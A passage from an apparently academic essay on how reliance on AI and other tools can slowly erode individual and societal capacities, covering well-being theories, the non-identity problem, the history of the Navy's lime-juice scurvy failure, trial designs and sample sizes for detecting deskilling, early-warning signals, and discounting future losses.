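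Jedlička is right that a forecast of this kind should include resistance. But he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters could put pressure on studios because the studios still needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. Resistance may therefore work only if it comes early. Kulveit and colleagues also think a state with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them before they grew.

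Their evidence is limited, because no state has ever been able to do without its people. The nearest cases they offer are *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute the argument, since even oil states need human officials and soldiers.

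### Is the ability worth having for its own sake?

Whether a capacity has final value depends partly on what makes a life go well. *Hedonists* think that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter in themselves. On this view, the touch screen harmed the Boston bakers if it made their days duller and benefited them if it made their days easier, but losing the ability to bake was not in itself a harm.

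On *preference-based* accounts, a life goes well when people get what they want. A worker who wanted to be a real baker lost something even if the new job was pleasant, but a successor who never wanted to bake did not. This makes slow losses harder to count as harms, because a change that lasts a generation also changes what people want. The subjects of Mill's despot may not want to govern themselves. A defender of these accounts can choose to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had tried the alternatives, but it is hard to know what someone would have wanted after an education she never received. Kulveit and colleagues face the same difficulty, since they judge institutions by how well they give people what they want and also accept that culture shapes those wants.

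*Perfectionists*, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, hold that developing and using human abilities is good in itself, so people can be content and still have lost something. But perfectionism rarely gives a reason to save a particular craft. Someone who stops spinning yarn and learns the violin may have developed her abilities further. The loss is more serious if it affects abilities that nearly every worthwhile activity draws on, such as reasoning, and if nothing equally demanding takes their place.

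Autonomy-based accounts value people's control over their own lives. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. On this view, judgement and diversity are part of a good life as well as a means to it. Losing the ability to navigate matters little, because a driver who follows a satnav has still chosen where to go. Losing political judgement matters more, although someone can autonomously decide to ignore politics. It is more worrying if nobody in a society could take part in politics even if they wanted to.

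In 1976 the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* sailed from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. The Hawaiians behind the voyage relied on Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, because their own tradition of long-distance navigation had lapsed. Although they could have reached Tahiti with modern instruments, they wanted to revive the skill to recover part of their history and show what their ancestors had been able to do. A perfectionist can say they were right to value the skill for its own sake, while a hedonist can point to the pride and enjoyment it brought them.

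The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as though they were doing them. But in 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, and many chose to stay in it. Perhaps some people who refuse the machine object less to an artificial life than to giving up the one they have.

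### If less would be bad, would more be good?

The same attachment could make people regret losing a capacity merely because they are used to having it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers. Of those with reliable service, 60% preferred to keep their service, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and only 6% chose the more reliable one.

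Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs *status quo bias*, and propose a test for it. Someone who thinks that both less and more of something would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be about right, since most possible levels are not. They designed the test for people who opposed safe ways of raising human intelligence. The Alignment Forum's entry *reversal test* applies it to people who oppose longer lives, who should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the current lifespan is best.

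Someone who regrets the decline of map-reading probably doesn't think people should read maps more than they did before satnavs. She can argue that practice takes time, so beyond some point more of it isn't worth the trouble. But a reliable satnav makes map-reading less useful, so that point is probably lower now than it used to be. Her argument therefore justifies keeping some skill, but not as much as people had before satnavs.

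The case for political judgement passes the test more easily. Mill wanted far more of his fellow citizens to gain experience in public office, not just to keep the judgement they already had. Learning externalities also give a reason to think the earlier level was too low, because people who ignore how their learning benefits others learn too little even before a new tool arrives. But anyone who opposes a loss of civic judgement on these grounds should also support more jury service, or something like it, even if AI makes no further progress.

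Bostrom and Ord add a second test, which separates the value of a thing from the difficulty of changing it. We could apply it to navigation by imagining that a solar storm disabled every navigation satellite for ten years, and everyone learned to use maps. When the satellites returned, nobody would want to make people forget what they had learned, so the skill would still be worth having. But few would think it worth the effort for everyone to keep practising. For many capacities, the real disagreement is about how much effort it takes to maintain them.

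### Who is worse off?

Some of the people harmed by losing a capacity are easy to identify. An accountant who has forgotten how to do her job without her software is worse off when the software disappears, and so is a trainee who never got the chance to learn. In the craft example, output falls below its old level in year 14, when someone who joined at 20 when the tool arrived is only 34. These people were alive when the tool arrived and would have done better later in their careers without it, though they also benefited from it in the earlier years.

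Mill expected a people under a good despot to decline over several generations, so some of the harm would fall on people not yet born, which is harder to explain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that must choose between conserving its resources and depleting them. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries than if it had conserved them. For many centuries after that, people will live much worse, because they will have to find alternatives to what their ancestors used up. Their lives will still be worth living.

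The *non-identity problem* challenges the seemingly obvious claim that Depletion harms those later people. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. A policy that affects a whole community changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. The people who live badly under Depletion can't say that Conservation would have been better for them, because under Conservation they would never have been born.

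A slow loss of capacity can have the same structure. Suppose a society hands its administration to AI systems, is governed excellently for a century, and then finds that nobody knows how to correct bad government. By then, the handover will have affected so many careers, journeys and meetings that the society's citizens would never have been born without it.

Parfit replied that the choice can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. He argued that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle explains the usual reaction to Depletion, but it doesn't cover policies that also change how many people will live. If we judge such policies by adding up everyone's welfare, a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living could count as better than a smaller one whose members flourish.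 Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he never found a theory that avoided it to his satisfaction.

Other philosophers have tried to show that the later people do have a complaint. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that an action can harm someone by putting her in a bad state, such as pain or serious illness, even if she would otherwise not have existed. This could cover people who suffer under a government they can't correct, but not people who live comfortably and can't read a map, because lacking that skill is not a bad state in the same sense. David Boonin instead accepts that policies like Depletion wrong nobody, however implausible that sounds.

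It may also help to consider the community as well as its members. A nation, a profession or a people can outlive all its current members. Hawaiians as a people would have existed whether or not their navigation tradition lapsed, so we can say the lapse left them worse off, even if no Hawaiian alive in 1970 would have been born had the tradition survived. This reply suits societal capacities particularly well, since the ability to train navigators or correct a government belongs to a group.

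It is hard to say why harm to a community matters if it isn't worse for any of its members. Someone who thinks that only individuals have interests will see "harm to a community" as a figure of speech. Communities can also make unfair demands, for example if a village forced its children to learn a dying craft so that the craft would survive. Over several centuries, a policy may also change which communities exist, so its effects may not be worse for any particular community either.

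A more modest version avoids some of these objections. Many people alive now care what becomes of their profession, language or country after they die, and have given years of work to it. If the institution they built can no longer do what they intended, their own lives have gone less well in that respect, on a preference-based account. These people exist whichever policy the society chooses. But the harm depends on how much the present generation cares, so people who had already stopped caring about self-government would not be harmed in this way by losing the ability to govern themselves.

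## How could a slow loss be detected in time?

People have to notice that a capacity is being lost before they can stop the loss, whoever it harms. The loss is hard to notice because people usually check results, which may stay good for years while the capacity declines.

### Why do slow losses hide?

Good everyday results can hide a loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. With a mediocre checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors on a normal day and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent one, it catches 99.3% on a normal day, but it stops paying for staff to practise and catches only 21.5% when the checker fails. An inspector who saw only a normal day would therefore rate the organisation with the less skilled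 staff more highly.

These figures come from an invented case in which an organisation foresees that skill will fade but decides that practice isn't worthwhile. It starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, so the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

People may also forget how things used to be. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured decline only from there. He called this *shifting baseline syndrome*. The same thing could happen in the craft example. Someone who joins in year 10, when unaided performance is 84, will have seen it fall by 10 points by year 20. The full fall since the tool arrived is 26 points, but she never saw the first 16. Older colleagues could tell her about them, but she might reasonably suspect that they idealise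 the past.

A loss of judgement is especially hard to notice because noticing it takes judgement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that people who rely on AI may become worse at telling when to trust it, and so rely on it more. Slower mental arithmetic worries them less, because calculators are reliable and the skill is self-contained, but a decline in critical thinking would affect how people evaluate everything else, including the AI. This feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has measured it over years. Asking people whether they have lost anything can't replace testing them, since the Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot didn't realise it.

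### The cure for scurvy that stopped working

Scurvy, caused by a lack of vitamin C, rots the gums, exhausts its victims and eventually kills them. *The Conquest of Scurvy* (Lloyd, 1963) reports that 1,051 of the 1,955 men on Commodore Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s died, nearly all of them from scurvy. Soon afterwards the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sick sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. In 1795 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, began issuing lemon juice regularly, and scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet.

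The Admiralty later replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Lloyd dates the change to around the time of the Crimean War in the 1850s, and the BBC's *James Lind* to the 1860s. Limes were cheaper, and Lind had suggested that lemons worked because they were acidic, which limes are too. But in the animal experiments reported in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice, the kind that ships could carry, didn't prevent scurvy at all.

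Few sailors still depended on the juice by then. Steamships had shortened sea passages, tinned food had improved, and the Navy no longer needed to keep large fleets at sea in peacetime. According to the 1918 paper, scurvy may take four to eight months to appear on a poor diet. A well-fed crew that reached port within two months would therefore probably have stayed healthy with lemon juice, lime juice or no juice. Crews who were already short of vitamin C when they sailed fell ill sooner, which may be why the Channel Fleet landed 2,400 cases of scurvy after a six-week cruise in 1780.

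Historians broadly support the idea that faster ships hid the failure, but they haven't measured how much. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) says that shorter journeys and better diets "complicated efforts to prove lime juice's efficacy". Lime juice may also have done some good. Hospital records from the Port of London show much less scurvy among merchant sailors after an Act of 1867 made their employers supply genuine juice. But steamships were spreading in the same years, so the whole decline can't be credited to the juice.

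Polar expeditions provided an accidental test, because they cut crews off from fresh food for long periods. The *Investigator* sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, and its crew stayed almost free of scurvy through two years of hardship. The *Alert* and the *Discovery* sailed in 1875 with lime juice, and their crews suffered severely by the end of the first winter. A doctor who compared the two expeditions might have suspected the limes. But the Navy had also called lemon juice "lime juice", so the old remedy seemed to have failed.

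*The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, wrongly concluded that lemon juice had not helped to end scurvy in the Navy. It argued that better sanitation, better quarters and shorter voyages might have ended the disease, and it was right that shorter voyages had helped. It favoured a new theory that tainted food caused scurvy. In the experiments it relied on, monkeys that ate meat from a tin left open for some days developed scurvy, even when they also had an apple or a banana every day. This seemed to count against the idea that fruit prevents scurvy, but by Lloyd's figures an apple has only about an eighth as much vitamin C as the same weight of lemon juice.

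In 1902, scurvy broke out on Captain Scott's first Antarctic expedition. One of its doctors blamed tainted meat, and the other blamed damp. Scott had the ship scrubbed and disinfected, encouraged exercise and replaced tinned meat with fresh seal, all at about the same time. When his men recovered, he couldn't tell which change had cured them. The cleaning showed that the ship had already been fairly dry and clean, so Scott and the second doctor gave up the damp theory, but they still didn't know what was wrong with the food.

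By 1900 doctors had lost a dependable remedy for scurvy and their agreement about why it worked, but some still had the right idea. Lloyd goes too far in concluding that knowledge of the disease had fallen back to its level in 1617, when a ship's surgeon recommended lemon juice but couldn't explain scurvy. The 1900 article itself quotes a leading textbook that still recommended fresh fruit and vegetables. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, lists a lack of fruit and vegetables as one of the two main theories of scurvy's cause at the time. Most doctors accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920.

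Faster ships removed the long voyages that would have exposed the Admiralty's mistake, but they didn't cause the mistake. Researchers eventually worked out what had gone wrong partly from the records of old expeditions, which showed who had carried which juice and who had fallen ill.

### What does it mean for help to cause a loss?

The doctors of 1900 had to guess what would have happened to the same crews with different juice. Anyone who suspects deskilling has the same problem, because deskilling is a difference between what people can do now and what they could have done without the help. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, turn this into a precise definition. They call it the *skilling effect*:

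skilling effect at time *t* = average of [Y(help before *t*, none at *t*) − Y(no help up to and including *t*)]

The skilling effect is the difference between two values of Y, the quality of the result when a person decides a case at time *t*, such as whether a patient gets the right diagnosis. The first is the result if she has had help with every earlier case and then loses it. Subtracted from this is the result for the same case if she has never had help. A negative effect is deskilling, and a positive one means that people have learned from the help.

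Wang and Baiocchi define three other effects alongside it, and an invented group of doctors shows how they differ.

| Help with earlier cases? | Help with this case? | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 82% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | No | 64% |

When doctors first use the tool, their diagnostic accuracy rises by 12 percentage points (the *immediate effect*). As they get used to it, perhaps checking its advice less, they lose 4 of those points (the *habituation effect*). Adopting the tool everywhere therefore raises accuracy by 8 points (the *global effect*). But the doctors' accuracy without the tool falls by 6 points (the skilling effect). Patients are better off as long as the tool works.

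On this definition, a tool can have a negative effect even if its users' skill never falls. Suppose trainees who use a tool for a year raise their unaided score from 50% to 60%, but would have reached 70% without it. Their skilling effect is −10 points, although comparing their scores before and after would show a gain. The definition therefore covers never-skilling as well as the loss of existing skill.

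### What else could explain a fall?

Researchers can't observe the same doctor with and without a tool over the same year, so they have to compare different people or different periods. Any difference they find may have other causes, such as the changes in patients and workload in the Polish colonoscopy study.

A withdrawal test, in which people work without the tool, can't by itself show whether they have forgotten how to do the task or have stopped trying. Researchers can tell these apart by rewarding accuracy equally for people who relied on the tool and people who didn't, recording how long they spend on each case, and repeating the test a few weeks later. If the people who relied on the tool catch up once they have a reason to concentrate, they still have the skill.

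People may do worse without having lost any skill if the tool has left them the hardest cases, as happens to Bainbridge's operators. Everyone in the comparison should therefore decide the same cases or be assigned cases at random. The test should also count false alarms. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who catch 21.5% of errors could catch 50.6% with no gain in skill by letting their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%.

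Training, equipment and the population can all change while a tool spreads, and these changes can affect test results. A comparison group tested in the same months without the tool goes through the same changes, so comparing the two groups cancels out their effect.

Comparisons between people who choose a tool and people who don't can suffer from selection bias, because those who choose it may already be weaker, busier or more ambitious. Random assignment prevents this at the start, but the bias can return if, for example, the weakest people quit when they lose the tool. Researchers should therefore follow people who drop out and count them in their original groups.

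### A trial with two staircases

Many trials randomise, case by case, whether to show the tool's advice. This works if each decision is separate, but people carry their habits from one case to the next. If relying on the tool quickly made the invented doctors worse without it, such a trial would compare 78% with 64% and report a gain of 14 points. Adopting the tool adds only 8 points, and the other 6 would come from the doctors' loss of skill.

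Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 accounted for changes in people's behaviour with repeated use. They propose randomly assigning each person to always receive advice, never receive it, start receiving it partway through, or stop receiving it partway through. The starting and stopping times vary between people and form two staircases on a chart, so Wang and Baiocchi call this a *stepped double wedge* design.

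To measure deskilling in the fourth month, researchers compare people who have just lost the tool with people who haven't had it yet. People were randomly assigned to the two groups, and both groups work unaided that month. Those who lost the tool stay without it until the trial ends, so researchers can see whether any gap between the groups closes within a few weeks, as it might if the cause were a bad habit, or persists.

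But dividing people among so many schedules leaves few on each. A trial of 20 doctors over five months would need at least ten schedules, with about two doctors on each. In simulations where people gradually come to trust the tool too much, the design estimates the tool's overall benefit more accurately than coin-tossing only when the trial is large. It needs about 175 people if this tendency is strong and more than 3,600 if it is weak.

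The design also assumes that the tool stays the same, but companies update chatbots every few months. A five-year study might therefore accurately measure the effects of a tool that nobody still uses. People may also teach what they learn from the tool to colleagues in the comparison group, which would spread its effects to that group. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole hospitals or sites.

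An ordinary staged rollout eventually gives everyone the tool, which leaves no comparison group. Measuring slow effects requires some people to go without it for years, including newcomers during their training. Those people, or their patients, may miss a benefit. People in the comparison group may also use the tool secretly, as 35% did in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

### How many people would a test need?

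Suppose that each person in a trial makes one unaided decision and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If about 86% are right, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.35. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.35² / *d*²

where *d* is the loss to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, which means that it will find a real loss of this size four times out of five.

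The loss appears squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the number of people required. If people lost 0.02 for every year they used a tool, or two more wrong decisions in every hundred, a trial would need these numbers:

| Years of use | Loss so far | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 530 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 190 |

A trial with 530 people in each group would probably miss the loss in its first year but detect it in its third. A smaller trial, with 190 in each group, would probably not detect it until the fifth year, when people would already be making ten more errors in every hundred decisions.

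Detection is even harder if people in the comparison group secretly use the tool. If 35% of them did and lost as much skill as the group given the tool, a true loss of 0.06 would look like 0.039, and the trial would need about 1,260 people in each group instead of 530.

Testing each person on more cases greatly reduces the number of people a trial needs, because a single right or wrong answer depends heavily on luck. Suppose lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 0.10 and luck accounts for the rest of the variation. With 20 cases each, about 610 people in each group could reveal a loss of 0.02, compared with 4,800 with one case each. Further cases help less and less. Even with unlimited cases, the trial would need about 390 people in each group because of the lasting differences between people.

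A national health service or a large employer could reach these numbers, but the Polish study, with 19 doctors, fell far short of them. A small study that finds no significant loss is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### What can whole-society figures show?

A trial can show how a tool affects the people who use it, but it can't easily show whether a society can still train experts or correct its own mistakes, because these abilities depend on many people and take decades to change. Governments and researchers have to rely on indicators to track them.

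The earliest sign is likely to be a fall in practice. In the craft example, practice falls by 40% as soon as the tool arrives, 14 years before output drops below its old level. But practice often isn't measured. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but Gan and Gan report that an audit three years later found that the regulator had no good way to know how often they did. Less practice doesn't prove a loss, because people might learn more from each hour than before.

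The number of people entering a profession gives a similar early signal. Imagine a profession of 1,000 people with 40-year careers, in which 25 retire and 25 join each year. If the number joining falls to 10 a year, membership will fall by only 15% in ten years, to 850, but the 60% drop in newcomers will be visible in the first year. But firms also hire fewer beginners in recessions or when demand for their work falls, so a drop in newcomers would not be enough to show that a tool was responsible.

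A headcount can also miss a shortage in one role. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, so the conference's ability to judge papers seemed to be growing faster than its workload. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so the number of papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. These counts don't measure how well the reviewers or area chairs judged the papers.

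The Survey of Adult Skills is the nearest thing to a withdrawal test for whole countries. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses it to test adults aged 16 to 65 in reading and mathematics. Between the first round, which began in 2011, and the second, in 2022 and 2023, average literacy rose significantly only in Finland and Denmark. It stagnated or fell in the other countries that took part in both rounds.

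Such a widespread result is worrying, but it doesn't show the cause. Populations had aged, migration had changed who was taking the test, and schools and reading habits had changed. The second round also used tablets, and people may have put in less effort. Chatbots can explain little of the decline, since ChatGPT appeared only while the second round was under way. The survey is therefore more useful as a baseline for later comparisons. Comparing people born in the same years across rounds could help separate ageing from other changes. But the rounds are about ten years apart, so the survey would detect a rapid loss late, and it tests reading and arithmetic far more directly than judgement.

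A measure of variety has to account for how widely people use each option as well as how many options there are. One common measure is the *effective number* of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten methods with a tenth of users each have an effective number of 10. If one method has 91% of users and the other nine have 1% each, the effective number is only 1.2, even though there are still ten methods. The result also depends on what counts as a different option, as it did for the many brands of American maize seed in 1970. A fall in the effective number also isn't enough to determine why people have come to agree.

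A more basic problem with all these indicators is that there may be no unaffected group to compare against. Researchers can sometimes compare regions or professions that adopted a tool at different times, for reasons unrelated to their skills. But when people everywhere draw on the same stock of knowledge, every region is affected. A country that banned chatbots would still find fewer new explanations on an international website, so it couldn't show what would have happened without chatbots.

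### Can a tipping point be seen coming?

Without a comparison group, researchers might look for warning signs in a single society's data. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described such signs for systems that can change abruptly, including lakes, climates and financial markets. Many of these systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called *critical slowing down*.

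A simple equation shows why it leaves traces in the data:

next year's deviation = *a* × this year's deviation + a new random shock

A deviation is the distance from the system's normal level, and *a* is the share of it that remains after a year. As *a* approaches 1, each year's figure resembles the last more closely. The deviations also become larger, because old shocks haven't faded before new ones arrive. The variance of the deviations is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − *a*²), so it grows about fourfold when *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even if the shocks stay the same. In a profession, we might look at how long trainees' unaided test scores take to recover after each hiring freeze.

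An experiment on a lake supports the idea that a slow change can be detected early. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported gradually adding predatory fish to a small American lake until its food web changed. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the researchers took frequent measurements, knew what change they were causing, and had a similar lake nearby for comparison.

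Societies rarely provide data of that quality. With 30 yearly figures, an estimate of 0.5 for *a* has a margin of error of about 0.3, so it can hardly distinguish a resilient system from a fragile one. Variance can also rise because the shocks have grown or the method of measurement has changed, and neither means that a collapse is near.

False alarms become a serious problem when tipping points are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 professions are close to a tipping point, and that a signal appears in 80% of those but also in 20% of the others. The signal would flag 4 professions correctly and 19 wrongly. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) found that researchers who test such signals only on systems known to have collapsed may find apparent warnings even where the collapse happened by chance.

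The signals can also miss a loss. The craft in the worked example closes 5% of the gap to its resting level each year, both before and after the tool arrives. Its value of *a* therefore stays at 0.95 while skill drops from 100 to 60, and the signals would not show the decline. They could help only with losses that approach a tipping point, like those in Lambiotte's model or in the shared-knowledge model with a high effort elasticity. For a smooth decline, testing unaided performance directly is simpler and more informative.

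### What would count against the worry?

A worry about slow losses can become impossible to refute if its defenders answer every reassuring result by saying that the harm will come later. They can avoid this by stating in advance which skill they expect to decline, in whom, by how much and by when.

The clearest evidence against a slow loss would be a long randomised trial that ruled out a loss large enough to matter. The trial would have to include both beginners and experts, and test them on both unfamiliar and routine cases. If the true effect is zero, showing that any loss is smaller than 0.02 takes about 4,800 people in each group, the same number as detecting a loss of 0.02. Customer-service agents worked faster during outages of their assistant than they had before they got it, which is some evidence against a loss in one fairly routine job.

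A real loss would also be less worrying if people could quickly reverse it. Researchers could give a short course to people who had relied on a tool for years, then measure how long they took to match colleagues who had never used it. If they caught up in two weeks, a firm could safely let the skill lapse for any work that could wait that long. An airline could not let its pilots' skills lapse, because a pilot may have only minutes to act in an emergency.

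The claim about whole societies is harder to test. Researchers would have to find out whether people who learned with a tool can train the next generation as well as their own teachers trained them. If their students did equally well unaided, and could still find errors in the tool, that would count strongly against the idea that help gradually uses up a society's expertise. Such a study would take many years, and researchers would need to record now how well teachers and students perform without help, so that they can compare later generations with this one.

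## How should later losses be weighed against present benefits?

A society that has measured both the benefit of a tool and the capacity it is losing still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the loss. The answer depends partly on what it compares. In the craft example, where a new tool raises output while skill slowly declines, output in year 10 is almost 105, compared with 100 before the tool and 84 if the craft gave up the tool that year. Both comparisons favour the tool, but neither includes what happens after year 10.

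Suppose the members of the craft have to decide only whether to use the tool for one more year. They would produce 21 more in year 10, but they would practise less, so their skill in year 11 would be 2 points lower than if they had gone back to working unaided. Because skill recovers slowly, they would produce 2 less in year 11, 1.9 less in year 12, 1.8 less in year 13 and so on, a total of 40. To judge the tool fairly, people have to compare the whole course of events with it and without it, not just the gain in year 10 with the loss in year 11.

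### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn showed how comparing options one step at a time can lead even a single, well-informed person astray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains his puzzle of the *self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating). Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to take the money. If he takes it every time, he ends up with $10 million but in agony, and wishes he had stayed at 0.

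He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a loop. Quinn thought most people resemble him in some way. For example, one more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't visibly change anyone's figure, but many bites together do.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applies the puzzle to groups. A community may value both its health and luxuries whose production pollutes the air. It can keep accepting one more month of pollution because no single month noticeably harms anyone's health. This can happen even when its members agree and none of them shifts the harm onto others. A society could therefore make the same mistake and lose a capacity even if it had no learning externalities and a single ruler, such as Mill's good despot, made every decision for the common good.

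### Is every step really worthwhile?

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, defends the reply that the self-torturer is wrong about some of the steps. A $10,000 payment may change his life at first, but it will hardly matter once he has almost $9 million. Each step also adds a little pain. At some setting the extra money stops being worth the extra pain, and he should stop there. Economists reason the same way about pollution. Society gains by allowing it up to the point where one more unit does more harm than good.

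Suppose, for illustration, that each step adds 1 unit of pain and the money from *n* steps is worth 20√*n* units in total. The money from the first step is worth 20 units. The money from the hundredth is worth 1.0025, still slightly more than the pain, so he should take that step, but the money from the next is worth only 0.9975. Compared with setting 0, he is 100 units better off at setting 100, no better off at 400, and 368 units worse off at 1,000.

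Budolfson also describes a difficulty for this reply. If the man starts at the best setting and may take only one more step, it would seem reasonable for him to accept $10,000 for a change he can't feel, even if he knows the step is slightly bad for him. In the invented example, he would lose only 0.0025 units. He does himself serious harm only if he reasons like this hundreds of times.

Knowing that a best stopping point exists doesn't help the man find it. Budolfson thinks nobody can know in advance what it is like to live with so much pain and so much money, and advises him to continue until he can tell that he has gone too far, and then stop. This is sensible for someone who feels the effects of each setting immediately, but it is bad advice about a slow loss. By the time the craft's output falls below its old level, about a fifth of its skill has gone and would take decades to rebuild.

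Other philosophers put more trust in plans. Michael Bratman argues that a rational person can choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, because she can foresee regretting it if she gives in every time. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think she doesn't need an exact point. Someone who should be writing a memo can always browse the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but she has to stop soon enough to finish. On either view, a society can reasonably refuse a step that looks harmless by itself.

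### The railway nobody voted to close

Many people's separate choices can also add up to a result that none of them wanted. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of a passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers but were slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little to continue, and the company closed it in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had stopped using it on fine days.

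Each traveller had decided only how to make one journey, while the company had to make a single, lasting decision about the line. Kahn pointed out that if a hundred customers' purchases produce some large change through the market, those customers would not necessarily have voted for it.

People often want a service to continue at someone else's expense, so the travellers' dismay doesn't prove that closing the line was a mistake. A fairer test is whether each of them would have agreed to pay a yearly fee to keep the trains running if the others paid too. If the fees would have covered the costs, the closure left them worse off. The same test could apply to a society's capacity to manage without a tool. People who happily use the tool every day might still be willing to pay something to keep that capacity. But the test would leave out people not yet born, who may need it most.

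### Adding up gains and losses in different years

Comparing two whole courses of action means weighing benefits and losses that fall in different years. Economists usually do this with a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which they reduce the weight of later benefits and losses. At a rate of 5%, losing 105 next year counts the same as losing 100 now.

In year *n*, the craft produces 50 × 0.95^*n* − 25 more with the tool than it did before. This is a gain of 25 at first, and it becomes a loss from year 14. If *r* is the discount rate, the total over an unlimited future is

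total = (1 + *r*) × [50/(*r* + 0.05) − 25/*r*]

| Discount rate | Gains, years 0 to 13 | Losses, year 14 onwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 145 | −360 | −215 |
| 5% | 136 | −136 | 0 |
| 7% | 128 | −64 | +64 |

The tool has the same effects in every row, but it is a bad choice at a discount rate of 3% and a good one at 7%. At 5% the gains and losses cancel, so if the craft could invest its early gains at 5% a year, the fund would be just large enough to make up every later shortfall. If its members spend those gains instead, their successors will have less.

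The result also depends on how long people will need the craft. If they stopped needing it after 30 years, the tool would be worth having even without discounting, because most of the losses would never happen.

### The Ramsey formula

The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked in 1928 how much a nation should save for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives from his work the formula that economists now use to choose a discount rate:

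*r* = δ + σ*g*

- δ is the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later.
- σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If σ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If σ is 2, it does a quarter as much good.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption.

The formula therefore contains two separate reasons to discount. The second part, σ*g*, gives less weight to what later people gain or lose because they will probably be richer, not because they are less important. In the same way, we might think a £100 fine is worse for a poor person than for a rich one.

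This reason for discounting applies only if later people are richer. Losing skill in one craft would hardly change a whole economy's growth. But a society that could no longer train experts or correct its mistakes might become poorer, and *g* would then be negative. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, with σ at 1.5 and δ at 0, the discount rate would be −1.5%, and later losses would count for more than present ones. Applying an ordinary discount rate to the loss of these abilities would assume that the society will stay prosperous, when that loss might make it poorer.

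### Should later people count for less?

The main ethical dispute is about δ. William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, economists who studied climate change, chose very different values for it. The table shows what their choices imply for the craft if growth is 2% a year.

| Economist | δ | σ | Discount rate | Total value of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 3.0% | −215 |
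| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | −496 |

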